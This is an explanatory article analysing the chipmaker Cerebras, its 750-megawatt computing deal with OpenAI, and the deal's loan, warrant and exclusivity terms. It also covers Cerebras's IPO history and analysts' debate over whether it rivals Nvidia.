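# Cerebras as a challenger to Nvidia after its January 2026 deal with OpenAI

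## Cerebras and the market for AI chips before January 2026

Cerebras Systems, a chip company in Sunnyvale, California, makes the largest processor on the market, a single chip the size of a silicon wafer. It sells the chip for artificial intelligence work, either in a machine or as computing time in data centres it runs. On 14 January 2026, Cerebras announced that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, would buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from it. The industry measures such orders by the electric power the machines draw. Cerebras later valued the order at more than $20 billion. Before the deal, it was a small company that got most of its revenue from one customer in Abu Dhabi. Partly because of this history, analysts still disagree on whether the order made Cerebras a serious rival to Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips.

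### Training, inference and the value of speed

Developers train an AI model by feeding it large amounts of data and adjusting its internal parameters until its output is accurate enough. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. Training brings in no income itself, and *Nvidia's Groq bet shows that the economics of AI chip-building are still unsettled* (Goldman, 2025) describes inference as the point at which AI stops being a sunk cost and becomes a service that people pay for. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that inference already accounted for more than 40% of AI-related revenue. He also predicted that it would grow a billionfold, though this was probably salesmanship.

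Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. A request goes through two stages. The first is prefill, in which the chip reads the whole prompt. All the tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them in parallel and is limited mainly by how much arithmetic it can do. The second is decode, in which the model produces its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, and for each one the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again. The usual measure of speed, tokens per second per user, describes decode, so it depends less on how fast a chip calculates than on how fast it can get data out of its memory.

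Operators process many users' requests together in a batch, so that each read of the model's weights from memory serves all of them. A larger batch makes each token cheaper but usually makes each user wait longer.

Speed hardly mattered for the first chatbots, because ordinary chips could easily generate text faster than people read it. An adult reads perhaps 250 words a minute, which is five or six tokens a second. Speed matters more for two later kinds of product, because users have to wait while the model generates text that mostly goes unread. Reasoning models generate a long stretch of intermediate text, in which they plan and check the work, before the final answer. Coding agents write software, run it, process the error messages and try again, often for many rounds.

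Asplund (2025) reported in *Cerebras vs Nvidia* that coding tools running on Cerebras chips produced more than 950 tokens a second, 13 times the speed of Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of Anthropic's leading models. A programmer would notice the difference, since a task of 20,000 tokens would take about 21 seconds at the higher speed and four and a half minutes at the lower. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chips, because the tools on Cerebras ran adapted open-source models rather than Sonnet.

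In the prospectus for its May 2026 share offering, Cerebras argued that delays break developers' train of thought and that developers abandon slow tools. It made the same case for research tools that search thousands of documents and for voice assistants, where even a one-second pause feels unnatural. Cerebras had a commercial interest in this argument, and plenty of inference runs without a user waiting for the result. A company sorting last month's invoices overnight, for example, cares more about price than speed. But coding tools were by then among the fastest-growing AI products, so demand for fast inference was no longer small.

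### What Nvidia had

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. It designed these chips to draw images, which takes huge numbers of simple calculations that can run at the same time. Neural networks turned out to need much the same kind of calculation. The company sells everything from single processors to complete racks.

Nvidia's position depends on more than its chips. It also developed CUDA, a platform that lets programmers control its GPUs directly, and AI developers have spent well over a decade writing code for it. A customer who moves to another maker's chip may have to rewrite and retest that code, and hire people who know the new system. In the *Risk Factors* of its September 2024 filing for a share offering, Cerebras called Nvidia "a dominant market leader" and said such competitors had established developer communities that it lacked, as well as wider customer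 relationships, more money, and better terms with suppliers. Supplier terms matter because a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, produces every Cerebras wafer. Cerebras had no long-term commitment from TSMC for capacity, while some of its competitors bought far more wafers from the same factories and could expect to come first in a shortage.

A challenger therefore needed a faster chip, customers who found the speed worth the trouble of leaving Nvidia's software, and enough wafers to supply them.

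### A chip the size of a wafer

Andrew Feldman and four colleagues founded Cerebras in 2015. They had worked together at SeaMicro, a server maker that the chip company AMD bought in 2012. Cerebras proposed to make a single chip from a whole wafer, the round slice of silicon on which a factory prints many copies of a circuit. Other chipmakers cut the copies apart, and builders of AI systems buy thousands of the resulting chips and wire them back together. Data travels far more slowly between chips than within one.

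Engineers had seen the appeal of a wafer-sized chip for decades, but every earlier attempt to sell one had failed. One reason is that all wafers contain flaws. A maker of small chips can throw away the bad ones, but a chip that covers the whole wafer will include the flaws. Cerebras filled the wafer with small identical units, added spares, and designed the chip to shut down faulty units and route around them. It took longer to work out how to power and cool a chip the size of a dinner plate without cracking it. The company spent about $200 million on that problem before it had a working product in 2019.

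Cerebras shipped its first system, the CS-1, in 2020. Its few buyers were mostly national laboratories and drug companies. The founders wrote in the 2026 prospectus that "the market wasn't ready". Asplund gives a less flattering and probably more useful account, in which the machines cost $2 million each, the customers were a small pool of state-backed research groups, and each sale took a long time. Revenue in 2022 was $24.6 million.

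Cerebras's growth came from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that began buying its large supercomputers for training models in 2023 and supplied 83% of that year's revenue of $78.7 million. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO, shows rapid revenue growth and declining losses* (2024), G42 committed in May 2024 to buying another $1.43 billion of Cerebras products by March 2025. That was 18 times Cerebras's 2023 revenue. The commitment turned into revenue slowly, since G42 accounted for 85% of revenue in 2024, or about $247 million, which is at most about a sixth of the amount it had committed.

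Cerebras also changed what it sold in 2024. That summer it opened an inference service on its own cloud, where customers send requests over the internet and pay by the token. A start-up could now try Cerebras without spending $2 million, and the code it had written for CUDA mattered much less because it never had to program the chip. Asplund named the search company Perplexity, the note-taking company Notion and two makers of coding tools, Windsurf and Cognition, among the customers. The coding companies wanted lower costs as well as speed, and sending some of their work to open-source models on Cerebras cost them less than paying a leading laboratory's prices for every request.

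Cerebras was unsure of this market when it entered it, and warned investors in the 2024 *Risk Factors* that the service might fail if demand for high-speed inference "does not exist or increase as expected". The new business also needed more capital up front than selling machines, because a company that sells tokens has to find, equip and power data centres before customers pay.

### The first attempt to go public

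Cerebras turned to the stock market to raise money on that scale. In a confidential draft filing sent to the US securities regulator in August 2024, Cerebras (2024) acknowledged that "one primary customer" supported a substantial part of its business. The public filing on 30 September showed that revenue for the first half of 2024 had risen to $136.4 million from $8.7 million a year earlier, and that 87% of it came from G42. All the other customers together had spent about $18 million in those six months.

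Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO* called the company an "alleged Nvidia competitor". The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer* was more favorable to the technology but noted how little government agencies and the big cloud companies had spent on it, given its advantages.

G42 also wanted a larger stake in Cerebras, which held up the offering. It had agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares by April 2025. Some members of Congress had worried about G42's links to China, and US officials were concerned that Gulf companies might give China access to American AI technology. Cerebras and G42 notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks. They then changed the deal so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, and withdrew the notice on the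 ground that CFIUS had no authority over such shares, according to NBC Miami's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO*.

On 8 October 2024, Seeking Alpha's *Nvidia competitor Cerebras may postpone IPO amid national security review* (2024) relayed a Reuters report that Cerebras would probably cancel the following week's meetings with investors because the national security review was still open.

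Every system that G42 had bought or ordered from Cerebras was to run in the United States, so none needed an export licence. This only partly addressed the security concern, because a machine's location does not determine who can use it remotely. The review continued for almost six more months, until Cerebras announced on 31 March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the share sale.

At the end of September 2025 Cerebras raised $1.1 billion from private investors led by the fund manager Fidelity, and on 3 October it withdrew its filing for an initial public offering. At first it said only that it did not intend to go ahead with the offering at that time. In a later, fuller statement, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO filing after $1.1B round* (2025), Cerebras called the old filing "stale" and the withdrawal an administrative step. That weekend Feldman conceded,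 in a post that Newsio reproduced from CNBC's coverage, that the company should have explained itself straight away.

The explanation is reasonably convincing. The national security review by CFIUS accounts for the delay up to March 2025, but it had been over for six months when Cerebras withdrew the IPO. *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025), from Renaissance Capital, a research firm that follows new listings, noted that Cerebras had not updated its prospectus since September 2024. Its latest figures therefore described a company that had barely begun to sell inference. The private round had also raised more than the roughly $800 million that Renaissance Capital had expected from the IPO, so Cerebras could afford to wait.

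Reports differed on whether G42 was still a shareholder. Echo Wang of Reuters reported on 19 December 2025 that Cerebras was about to file again, for a listing in the second quarter of 2026, and that according to one source the new papers no longer listed G42 as an investor. When the filing became public in April 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* reported that G42 still held about 1%, which it had bought for $40 million in 2021. Both reports may be right, since a company's list of its principal shareholders can leave out a stake that small. G42 had mattered most as a customer, and buyers from Abu Dhabi still supplied most of Cerebras's revenue in 2025.

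### How Cerebras looked in December 2025

SiliconANGLE's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems rekindles IPO plans, targeting early 2026 listing* (2025), published on 21 December, said Cerebras had a reputation as "one of the few viable alternatives" to Nvidia's chips, but added that talk of an AI bubble might end the opportunity for a listing. The reputation rested mainly on speed, which Cerebras advertised as more than 2,000 tokens a second on large models. Nobody outside the company yet had its sales figures for the year.

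Three days later, on Christmas Eve, Nvidia announced a $20 billion deal to license the technology of Groq, another start-up with chips built for fast inference, and to hire most of its staff. The deal was a boost for all such start-ups, and its price was about 69 times Cerebras's revenue for 2024. Karl Freund, an analyst at Cambrian-AI Research, thought Nvidia had either found that customers didn't accept its claims for GPUs in inference or had seen promise in Groq's approach of keeping a model in memory on the chip. The other company he named as taking that approach was D-Matrix, a start-up backed by Microsoft. Goldman's article of 30 December, which quoted him, did not mention Cerebras.

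*After Nvidia's Groq deal, meet the other AI chip startups* (Goldman, 2026), published on 5 January, quoted Freund as saying that Cerebras was "sitting pretty". He meant that it was an attractive takeover target, which a buyer would do well to acquire before a listing raised the price. Feldman, who had an interest in saying so, argued that the belief that GPUs were all anyone needed had protected Nvidia from competition, and that the Groq deal had ended that protection. In his part of the market, he wrote, speed "isn't a feature—it's the entire value proposition".

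Others were less sure. Matt Murphy of the investment firm Menlo Ventures said it was hard to tell which chip start-ups had something significant and which were just benefiting from a strong market. Naveen Rao, who had just raised $475 million for a rival design, thought Cerebras and Groq were well placed for the present but not disruptive, because they were still refining the same kind of digital machine that the industry had built for 80 years.

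Freund portrayed Cerebras as an acquisition target for a larger company, far from an equal to Nvidia. That view was already out of date, because Cerebras had signed its agreement with OpenAI in December and would announce it nine days after Goldman's article appeared.

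## What OpenAI and Cerebras agreed

OpenAI and Cerebras announced on 14 January 2026 that Cerebras would supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing capacity. Neither company's statement gave a price. OpenAI (2026) said the capacity would come online in several stages through 2028 and make its products respond faster. Sachin Katti of OpenAI called the company's computing supply a "resilient portfolio", to which Cerebras would add a fast option for inference. Cerebras (2026) said the rollout would begin in 2026 and be the world's largest deployment of high-speed inference.

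The first reported price, more than $10 billion, came from unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026), which also reported that Cerebras would host the equipment. OpenAI was therefore buying computing capacity in data centres that Cerebras would have to find and run. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI commits to buying $10B+ worth of AI compute capacity from Cerebras* (2026) took the same figure from the Wall Street Journal and described the order as "up to" 750 megawatts, which left it unclear whether OpenAI had to take the full amount.

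Cerebras settled that point, and disclosed much else, in the prospectus for its share offering, which it made public on 17 April.

### The order

Cerebras dated the contract, a "master relationship agreement", to December 2025 in its prospectus but did not give the day. OpenAI's warrant expires no later than 24 December 2035, and warrants often run for ten years. If this one does, the two companies signed on 24 December 2025, the same day that Nvidia announced its deal with Groq.

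Cerebras must deliver the 750 megawatts, and OpenAI must pay for them whether or not it uses them, an arrangement known as take-or-pay. Each tranche runs for three or four years after Cerebras deploys it, and OpenAI can extend that to a maximum of five. OpenAI pays fees as the tranches arrive and also reimburses certain data centre costs, such as rent, power and security. It has some choice in how it takes delivery, and Cerebras warned that this choice would affect the split of Cerebras's revenue between hardware and cloud.

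According to Claw Times, a news site citing CNBC, Cerebras is to deliver 250 megawatts in each of 2026, 2027 and 2028. That is consistent with the prospectus, which treats an "initial 250 MW" separately for the loan and the accounts.

OpenAI also has an option to buy another 1.25 gigawatts, for deployment by the end of 2030, which would bring the total to 2 gigawatts. Cerebras did not disclose a price for the option. Headlines that put the deal at 2 gigawatts include this extra capacity, which OpenAI may never buy.

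The companies also agreed to work together on design. In their letter to investors, Cerebras's founders said OpenAI and Cerebras would "co-design future models for future Cerebras hardware". In principle this could greatly benefit both companies, since OpenAI could shape a model to suit the chip's memory and Cerebras could plan its next chip around models that do not exist yet. Elsewhere in the prospectus, Cerebras described the work more modestly as "collaboration on engineering development and integrations" and listed it among the services that come with the capacity.

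### From $10 billion to $20 billion

On 16 April, the day before the prospectus came out, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Cerebras more than $20 billion over three years and might receive a stake in the company. Reuters' *OpenAI to spend more than $20 billion on Cerebras chips, receive stake* (2026) repeated the report alongside the January figure of more than $10 billion. Another copy of the story, Reuters' *OpenAI to Pay Startup Cerebras $20 Billion for Chips, Stake* (2026), added that the "newer commitments" were double the earlier ones. Most readers would have concluded that OpenAI had enlarged its order.

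It almost certainly had not. SiliconANGLE (2026), writing about the prospectus a day later, linked the $20 billion to the December agreement and the same 750 megawatts. The accounts in the prospectus are better evidence. They show that on 31 December 2025, two weeks before the announcement, Cerebras already had a backlog of $24.6 billion, meaning contracted work that it had yet to deliver or book as revenue. Cerebras attributed "a significant amount" of this to OpenAI. Its revenue for all of 2025 was $510 million, so any other single customer is unlikely to account for more than a small part of the backlog.

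The accounts also list the important events between the end of the year and 31 March 2026, including the OpenAI loan, a preliminary agreement with Amazon's cloud division and a large data centre lease in Canada. They list no change to OpenAI's order. Cerebras (2026) still described the deal as 750 megawatts valued at more than $20 billion when it published its first-quarter results in June.

The Information was right about the amount and the stake, but it was a mistake to read the difference from January as new business. "Over three years" is also misleading, because Cerebras has roughly three years to deploy the capacity, and OpenAI keeps paying for each tranche for years after that. Cerebras expected to book only about 15% of its backlog as revenue by the end of 2027, and about 42% after 2029.

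It is less clear why the January figure was so low. "More than $10 billion" was not false, and the sources may have given a cautious minimum. Or they may have left out the data centre costs that OpenAI reimburses, but those cannot explain the whole gap. The backlog includes them only for the first 250 megawatts, so they would have to come to $40 million a megawatt to account for the missing $10 billion. That is three times what the January figure implied for the computing itself. OpenAI will reimburse the costs of the other 500 megawatts on top of the backlog, so its final bill should be higher than the 2025 accounts suggest.

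The correction doubles the price OpenAI pays per megawatt, from $13.3 million on a $10 billion total to $26.7 million on a $20 billion total. Over three or four years, the higher price comes to between $6.7 million and $8.9 million per megawatt a year. Both totals are minimums, so the true prices are somewhat higher. Any comparison with other suppliers that used the January figure made Cerebras look about half as expensive as it was.

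### The loan

OpenAI lent Cerebras about $1.0 billion in January 2026 to speed up its engineering, manufacturing and data centre expansion. Cerebras had no debt at the end of 2025 and about $1.3 billion in cash and securities, some of it restricted to work for particular customers. It raised another $1.0 billion by selling shares to private investors early in 2026, so OpenAI supplied about half of the new money Cerebras needed to fill OpenAI's order.

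The loan carries 6% interest, or about $60 million a year on the full amount. Cerebras can repay in cash or in computing capacity, hardware or services, and OpenAI waives the interest on whatever is not repaid in cash. If Cerebras delivers as planned and repays in kind, the loan works much like an interest-free advance on OpenAI's own purchases. Cerebras repays in equal instalments over three years, starting only after it has delivered all of the first 250 megawatts. The final repayment date is 31 December 2032.

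If the agreement ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the whole balance of up to $1 billion at once, with interest, just as it loses its largest contract. OpenAI can also tell the bank holding the money to stop taking instructions from Cerebras, and can then decide what happens to whatever remains in the account. Certain other trigger events give OpenAI the same powers.

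### The warrant

A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. In December 2025 Cerebras gave OpenAI a warrant for 33,445,026 shares at $0.00001 each, or $334 for all of them. In practice, Cerebras is giving the shares away as OpenAI meets certain conditions. Amazon's cloud division also negotiated a warrant, for far fewer shares and at a price of $100 each.

OpenAI can buy the shares only once they vest, and they vest in parts:

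| Shares | Part of the warrant | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,459,337 | 13% | Cerebras receives OpenAI's loan | January 2026 |
| 5,574,171 | 17% | Cerebras's market value exceeds $40 billion, using a 30-day average share price, or OpenAI makes certain fee payments, whichever comes first | June 2026 |
| 23,411,518 | 70% | Committed delivery dates for computing capacity arrive | In stages; the last shares vest only if OpenAI buys the full 2 gigawatts |

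Private investors were paying $89.02 a share for Cerebras early in 2026. At that price, the 4.5 million shares that vested for OpenAI with the loan were worth about $397 million. No ordinary lender would expect that on top of 6% interest for lending $1 billion, but the loan was part of a much larger deal, so it makes little sense to treat the shares as the price of the loan alone.

The $40 billion condition was not demanding either. Cerebras had about 223 million shares after the May offering, so it needed an average share price of roughly $179. It sold the new shares at $185, and trading opened at $350, so the shares only had to hold their offering price for the averaging period. The June date suggests that this condition, rather than the fee payments, released the second part of the warrant.

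OpenAI could thus collect 30% of the warrant even if Cerebras had not delivered most of the capacity. Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026) pointed out in April that OpenAI need not spend the full $20 billion to receive a good part of its potential stake.

OpenAI had not used its right by the end of March, when the only non-voting shares belonged to G42 and the owner of a data centre that Cerebras was leasing. OpenAI has since exercised the parts that vested in January and June, paying about $100 for just over 10 million shares. That is about 4.3% of the company, based on the share count after the offering.

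With the full warrant, OpenAI would hold about 13% of the shares on the same count, or about 11% if the count also included Amazon's warrant and the options and share awards that Cerebras has promised its staff. The Information's estimate of up to 10% was probably on a similar basis.

The deal gives OpenAI little say in running Cerebras. The warrant is for Class N shares, which carry no vote. Each converts into one Class A share, the kind that trades on Nasdaq, but the earlier shareholders' Class B shares have 20 votes each. Even if OpenAI received and converted every share in the warrant, it would have less than 1% of the votes. OpenAI can require Cerebras to register the shares for resale, which would make them easier to sell on the market.

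#### What the shares are worth to OpenAI

The warrant is easiest to understand as a rebate on what OpenAI buys. Cerebras accounts for it similarly, deducting its value from revenue over time. The size of the rebate depends on the share price and on what 2 gigawatts would cost. Cerebras has not published a price for the optional capacity, so the following calculation is only an illustration, which assumes that OpenAI would pay the same price per megawatt as it does for the first 750.

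At $26.7 million a megawatt, 2 gigawatts would cost $53.3 billion. All 33,445,026 shares would be worth $6.19 billion at the offering price of $185, equivalent to an 11.6% rebate on that cost. At $97.75, a price the shares fell to later in the year, they would be worth $3.27 billion, or 6.1%. OpenAI's rebate grows when Cerebras's shares rise, and its own order is one of the main reasons for investors to buy them.

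The Information also reported that OpenAI's spending could reach $30 billion and bring it warrants for as much as 10% of Cerebras, according to Particle.news' *Cerebras Files for IPO as Reports Tie OpenAI to Multibillion-Dollar Deal*. The $30 billion figure does not fit this picture. Full vesting takes 2 gigawatts, and $30 billion for 2 gigawatts would be only $15 million a megawatt, close to the price that the January reports implied. Perhaps the option is far cheaper than the firm order, or perhaps the $30 billion covers less than the full 2 gigawatts. If $30 billion is the right total for 2 gigawatts, the rebate at $185 a share would be about 21%.

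### Exclusivity and the right to leave

Cerebras disclosed in the risk factors of its prospectus that some of its contracts, including OpenAI's, restrict it from working with "certain named competitors" of those customers or selling them certain products. Cerebras did not publish the names. The obvious candidates are other developers of leading AI models, such as Anthropic and Google, but that is a guess.

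Cerebras admitted that the restrictions might prevent it from doing business with "major technology companies" and make it harder to widen its customer base. This was a large concession because Cerebras already depended on so few customers. The ban does not cover every competitor of OpenAI's partners, since Cerebras signed a preliminary agreement with Amazon's cloud division in March 2026. That agreement has its own exclusivity terms.

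OpenAI can still buy computing from other suppliers. Cerebras warned that OpenAI might get more of its computing from competitors, and Katti's talk of a portfolio suggests the same. OpenAI must pay for the 750 megawatts regardless, but whether it buys more depends on whether it still prefers Cerebras when it decides on the option.

OpenAI can also end the agreement, in whole or in part, if Cerebras misses its delivery dates or if the service fails too often. If Cerebras delivers late, OpenAI receives credits against its monthly fees. Besides delivering the total number of megawatts, Cerebras must spread the capacity over a specified number of data centres, with a minimum amount in each.

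The warrant gives OpenAI a reason to hesitate before using this right. It lapses five business days after the last binding purchase commitment or payment obligation under the agreement ends, so OpenAI would lose any unvested shares if it terminated the whole agreement. The shares that depend on delivery dates would be worth about $2.3 billion at $97.75 each, although OpenAI would have to buy the full 2 gigawatts to get them all. If OpenAI left because of Cerebras's failures, Cerebras would lose the revenue and might have to repay the loan, while OpenAI would keep the 10 million shares it already had.

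### Older ties between the companies

In its January announcement, Cerebras said that its teams and OpenAI's had "met frequently since 2017" and had shared research and early work. Both companies were young then, and Cerebras was two years away from a working product.

*Nvidia Rival Cerebras Systems To Power OpenAI With Massive 750 Megawatt Computing* (Sen, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also worked with Cerebras more recently to run its gpt-oss models, whose parameters anyone can download, on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI had done the same for chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD. It therefore had some experience running its own models on Cerebras's chip before it committed $20 billion, though not its most capable ones.

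Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also had a personal stake in Cerebras. Fahrutdinov reported in *Sam Altman made tens of millions of dollars on OpenAI partner's IPO* that Altman began investing in the company in 2017, and that court documents from his legal battle with Elon Musk showed he held 89,373 shares. Those shares were worth $3.2 million at the $36.23 per share that private investors paid in autumn 2025, $16.5 million at the offering price in May 2026, and $31.3 million when trading opened at $350.

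Altman led OpenAI when it placed the order with Cerebras, and he owned Cerebras shares at the time. This was a clear conflict of interest, though a small one relative to the deal. He held about 0.04% of Cerebras, far below the 5% at which the prospectus had to name a shareholder, and OpenAI earned 50 times as many shares by making the loan.

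## How analysts and the press read the deal

Commentators have understood the agreement in three main ways. Some think it made Cerebras a credible rival to Nvidia. Others think OpenAI chose Cerebras as a specialist supplier for the small part of its work that has to be fast, and left the rest with Nvidia. A more sceptical group focuses more on the contract than the chip, and thinks Cerebras replaced its dependence on Abu Dhabi with dependence on OpenAI. Commentators writing before mid-April 2026 thought the order was worth half as much as it was, and did not know about the loan or the warrant.

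### First reactions in January

Andrew Feldman made the largest claim on the first day, saying in a Bloomberg interview reprinted by The Edge Singapore (2026) that the deal "launches us into the big league" and would bring high-speed inference into the mainstream. He said OpenAI had picked an unfamiliar design because it was faster. The trade press mostly agreed. insideHPC's *Cerebras Scores $10B Deal with OpenAI* (2026) suggested that the processor's move out of its niche "may have come today", and Morgan (2026) expressed much the same opinion in the headline *Cerebras Inks Transformative $10 Billion Inference Deal With OpenAI*. These writers were relying on a press release, a leaked price and Feldman's interviews.

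In January the press treated OpenAI as the solution to Cerebras's reliance on one customer. SiliconANGLE and Sen both expected the order to spread revenue beyond G42. Sen also reported Feldman's plan to build three very large customers by starting with one, keeping it happy and then winning the second. The plan is sensible enough, but it implies that Cerebras would depend on a single buyer for some time.

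Analysts and reporters doubted OpenAI's finances more than Cerebras's chip. SiliconANGLE noted that OpenAI had taken in about $13 billion in 2025 and had signed about $600 billion of cloud contracts. Sam Altman answered that the payments were due in stages and that future growth would cover them. The Cerebras order was equal to about 3% of those contracts, even at its true price of more than $20 billion.

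### What OpenAI and Nvidia said about it

On 2 February, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI is unsatisfied with some Nvidia chips and looking for alternatives* (2026) gave both enthusiasts and sceptics their best evidence. Seven people told Reuters that OpenAI was unhappy with how fast Nvidia's hardware produced answers in certain jobs, mainly software development and AI systems communicating with other software. One source said OpenAI staff blamed GPUs for some of the weaknesses of Codex, the company's coding product. The evidence for the sceptics was that OpenAI wanted the new hardware to eventually supply only about 10% of its computing for inference.

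OpenAI responded that it relied on Nvidia for "the vast majority" of its inference and that Nvidia gave the best performance per dollar. It had a good reason to speak well of Nvidia, because it was negotiating with the company at the time over an investment of up to $100 billion. Still, the statement is consistent with the 10% figure. Performance per dollar is also different from speed, so OpenAI could have been sincere and still wanted Cerebras for jobs where users would pay extra for faster responses. On 30 January, Altman had told reporters that coding customers would pay a premium for speed and that casual ChatGPT users cared less about it.

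Jensen Huang gave Nvidia's most direct answer in March, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026). He said he had not known about OpenAI's deal with Cerebras and that it "wouldn't have changed anything". He said he would have chosen Groq's design anyway because it made more sense for Nvidia. Feldman told the Wall Street Journal that Nvidia had not wanted to lose the fast inference business at OpenAI, "and we took that from them".

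The dates partly support Huang's account. He said Nvidia began working with Groq about six months before their December deal, around the middle of 2025, and OpenAI and Cerebras signed preliminary terms only in November. His indifference to Cerebras is harder to believe, because Reuters reported that Nvidia had approached Cerebras about an acquisition and been turned down. A Reuters source also said the Groq deal ended OpenAI's own talks with Groq. Nvidia plainly cared who supplied this kind of chip, whether or not it knew about Cerebras's contract with OpenAI.

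Huang said the value of fast inference depends on a company's customers. If two-thirds of its users pay nothing, he said, the extra hardware adds cost and takes power away from the servers those users need. But a company with a profitable coding product, like Anthropic or OpenAI, could raise its revenue by offering faster answers. Huang said he would gladly pay for a coding service that ran ten times faster for his own engineers. A year earlier, Nvidia had presented its GPUs as suitable for the whole range, from cheap bulk work to the quickest replies. When his interviewer, Ben Thompson, pressed him on this, Huang said GPUs still covered that range better than any other system, but that Groq's chips would extend it at the fast end. By March, Nvidia and its challenger therefore agreed that some customers needed something faster than a GPU, but disagreed about who should sell it.

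### The case that Cerebras became a rival

People who see Cerebras as a real rival to Nvidia usually argue that demand is moving from training to inference, that customers will pay more for fast inference, and that GPUs cannot match Cerebras's speed. They also cite OpenAI, in their view the industry's best-informed buyer, which tested the chip and then committed billions of dollars to using it in live products.

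The best evidence for the second step comes from former sceptics. In *Cerebras*, an analysis published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis on 13 May, Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) admitted that the firm had historically disliked chips built around fast on-chip memory. Its staff changed their minds partly because of their own spending. Anthropic sold a "fast mode" of Claude Opus 4.6 at six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed, and in April it accounted for 80% of SemiAnalysis's AI spending. Many of the firm's engineers then refused to switch to Opus 4.7, a newer and better model, because it had no fast mode.

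SemiAnalysis is one firm, and an unusually heavy user, but it was paying with its own money. Its example is better evidence of demand for speed in general than of demand for Cerebras. Fast mode produced a little over 100 tokens a second at its best and later about 70. Xie and colleagues also published tests of Nvidia's GB300 systems at 120 tokens a second per user. So customers were paying a large premium for speeds that GPUs could reach. Cerebras needs them to pay a further premium for 1,000 tokens a second or more.

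Feldman expects demand for fast inference to follow the path of web search, where instant results began as a luxury and then became the only kind anyone wanted. At an event alongside Nvidia's developer conference he asked, "How big is the market for slow search?" In *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, written for the research firm Futurum on 22 April, Burke (2026) made this the central argument for the share offering, saying that fast inference is a separate market and needs its own hardware. Sean Lie, Cerebras's chief technology officer, said coding came first because an agent works through many rounds and the delays add up. The search analogy is limited, however, because web users never paid extra for quick results. Unless the price of fast tokens falls towards that of slow ones, many buyers will keep choosing slow ones for work that can wait.

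Burke also thought OpenAI might have ordered too little. If Codex-Spark, the coding model that OpenAI runs on Cerebras, spread as quickly as ChatGPT had, it could use all 750 megawatts within 18 to 24 months. Burke compared this with a three-to-four-year timeline in the prospectus, but that is how long OpenAI pays for each tranche after it arrives. Cerebras is due to finish delivering in 2028. In Burke's scenario, OpenAI would run short of Cerebras capacity before the order was complete and would have good reason to take up its option on another 1.25 gigawatts. Burke concluded that the share offering could establish a new chip seller on the scale of AMD and perhaps, eventually, of Nvidia.

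The last step of the argument, that OpenAI's choice proves the technology, appeared before the prospectus. *Cerebras*, by the financial data company Daloopa, called OpenAI "the most powerful external validator available" because OpenAI's engineers had examined the design before the company committed its money. Matt Bryson of the broker Wedbush went further in June, according to Barchart's *Analysts Flood Cerebras Systems CBRS With Buy Calls*. He said that the most important part of the Cerebras story was that OpenAI and Amazon had decided to buy from the company, and that rivals could not easily copy the design.

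#### What the bank forecasts amount to

Bryson was one of many analysts who began covering the company on 8 June. Cherian (2026), in *Cerebras shares climb as Wall Street brokerages back AI chip strategy*, counted at least nine firms, including Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Barclays and UBS. Those four had run the share sale and had to wait 25 days after the listing before publishing research. Joseph Moore and colleagues at Morgan Stanley wrote of "a first-mover advantage against Nvidia". Invezz's *Cerebras jumps 17% as Wall Street backs the Nvidia challenger's AI strategy* (2026) quoted Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho, who called Cerebras the industry leader in fast inference, but named the company's small number of large customers as the main risk.

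Banks rarely advise clients to sell shares that the banks have just sold them, so their recommendations are weak evidence. The forecasts behind those recommendations are more useful because anyone can check them against the contract.

| Analyst | Forecast | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Moore, Morgan Stanley | Fast inference may reach 10% or more of inference hardware sales in a few years | Cerebras revenue of $6 billion by 2028 |
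| Matt Bryson, Wedbush | Revenue growth averaging 137% a year for three years | About $6.8 billion in 2028, starting from 2025 |
| Timothy Arcuri, UBS | OpenAI's order, with Amazon as a later extra | $11 billion in 2029 |
| Citigroup | 40% to 50% of a $130 billion market for fast inference | $52 billion to $65 billion, if the market figure is annual |

Cerebras expected to record about 43% of its year-end backlog, or $10.6 billion, as revenue in 2028 and 2029. That averages $5.3 billion a year, mostly from OpenAI. Moore and Bryson were therefore forecasting little more than delivery of OpenAI's existing orders. To reach Arcuri's figure, Cerebras would need additional revenue, such as from Amazon, the option, or the data centre costs that OpenAI will reimburse on later tranches. Only Citigroup's estimate, reported in Stocktwits' *This New AI Stock Is Down 35% Since IPO*, would put Cerebras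 anywhere near Nvidia's size.

Burke put Nvidia's GPU revenue at $34.2 billion a quarter. At that rate, Nvidia would take in Moore's $6 billion in about 16 days. Morgan Stanley argues that Cerebras leads Nvidia in one growing kind of product, which is a much smaller claim than calling Cerebras a rival.

### The case that Cerebras is a specialist

In *OpenAI's side chip*, an April update for the research firm Sacra, Asplund (2026) took the narrower view. He described Cerebras as the leading independent challenger in AI chips now that Groq's team worked for Nvidia, but said it served only the part of demand where delay matters. He did not mean this as a criticism, and reported that Cerebras expected that part to grow quickly as reasoning models and coding agents spread.

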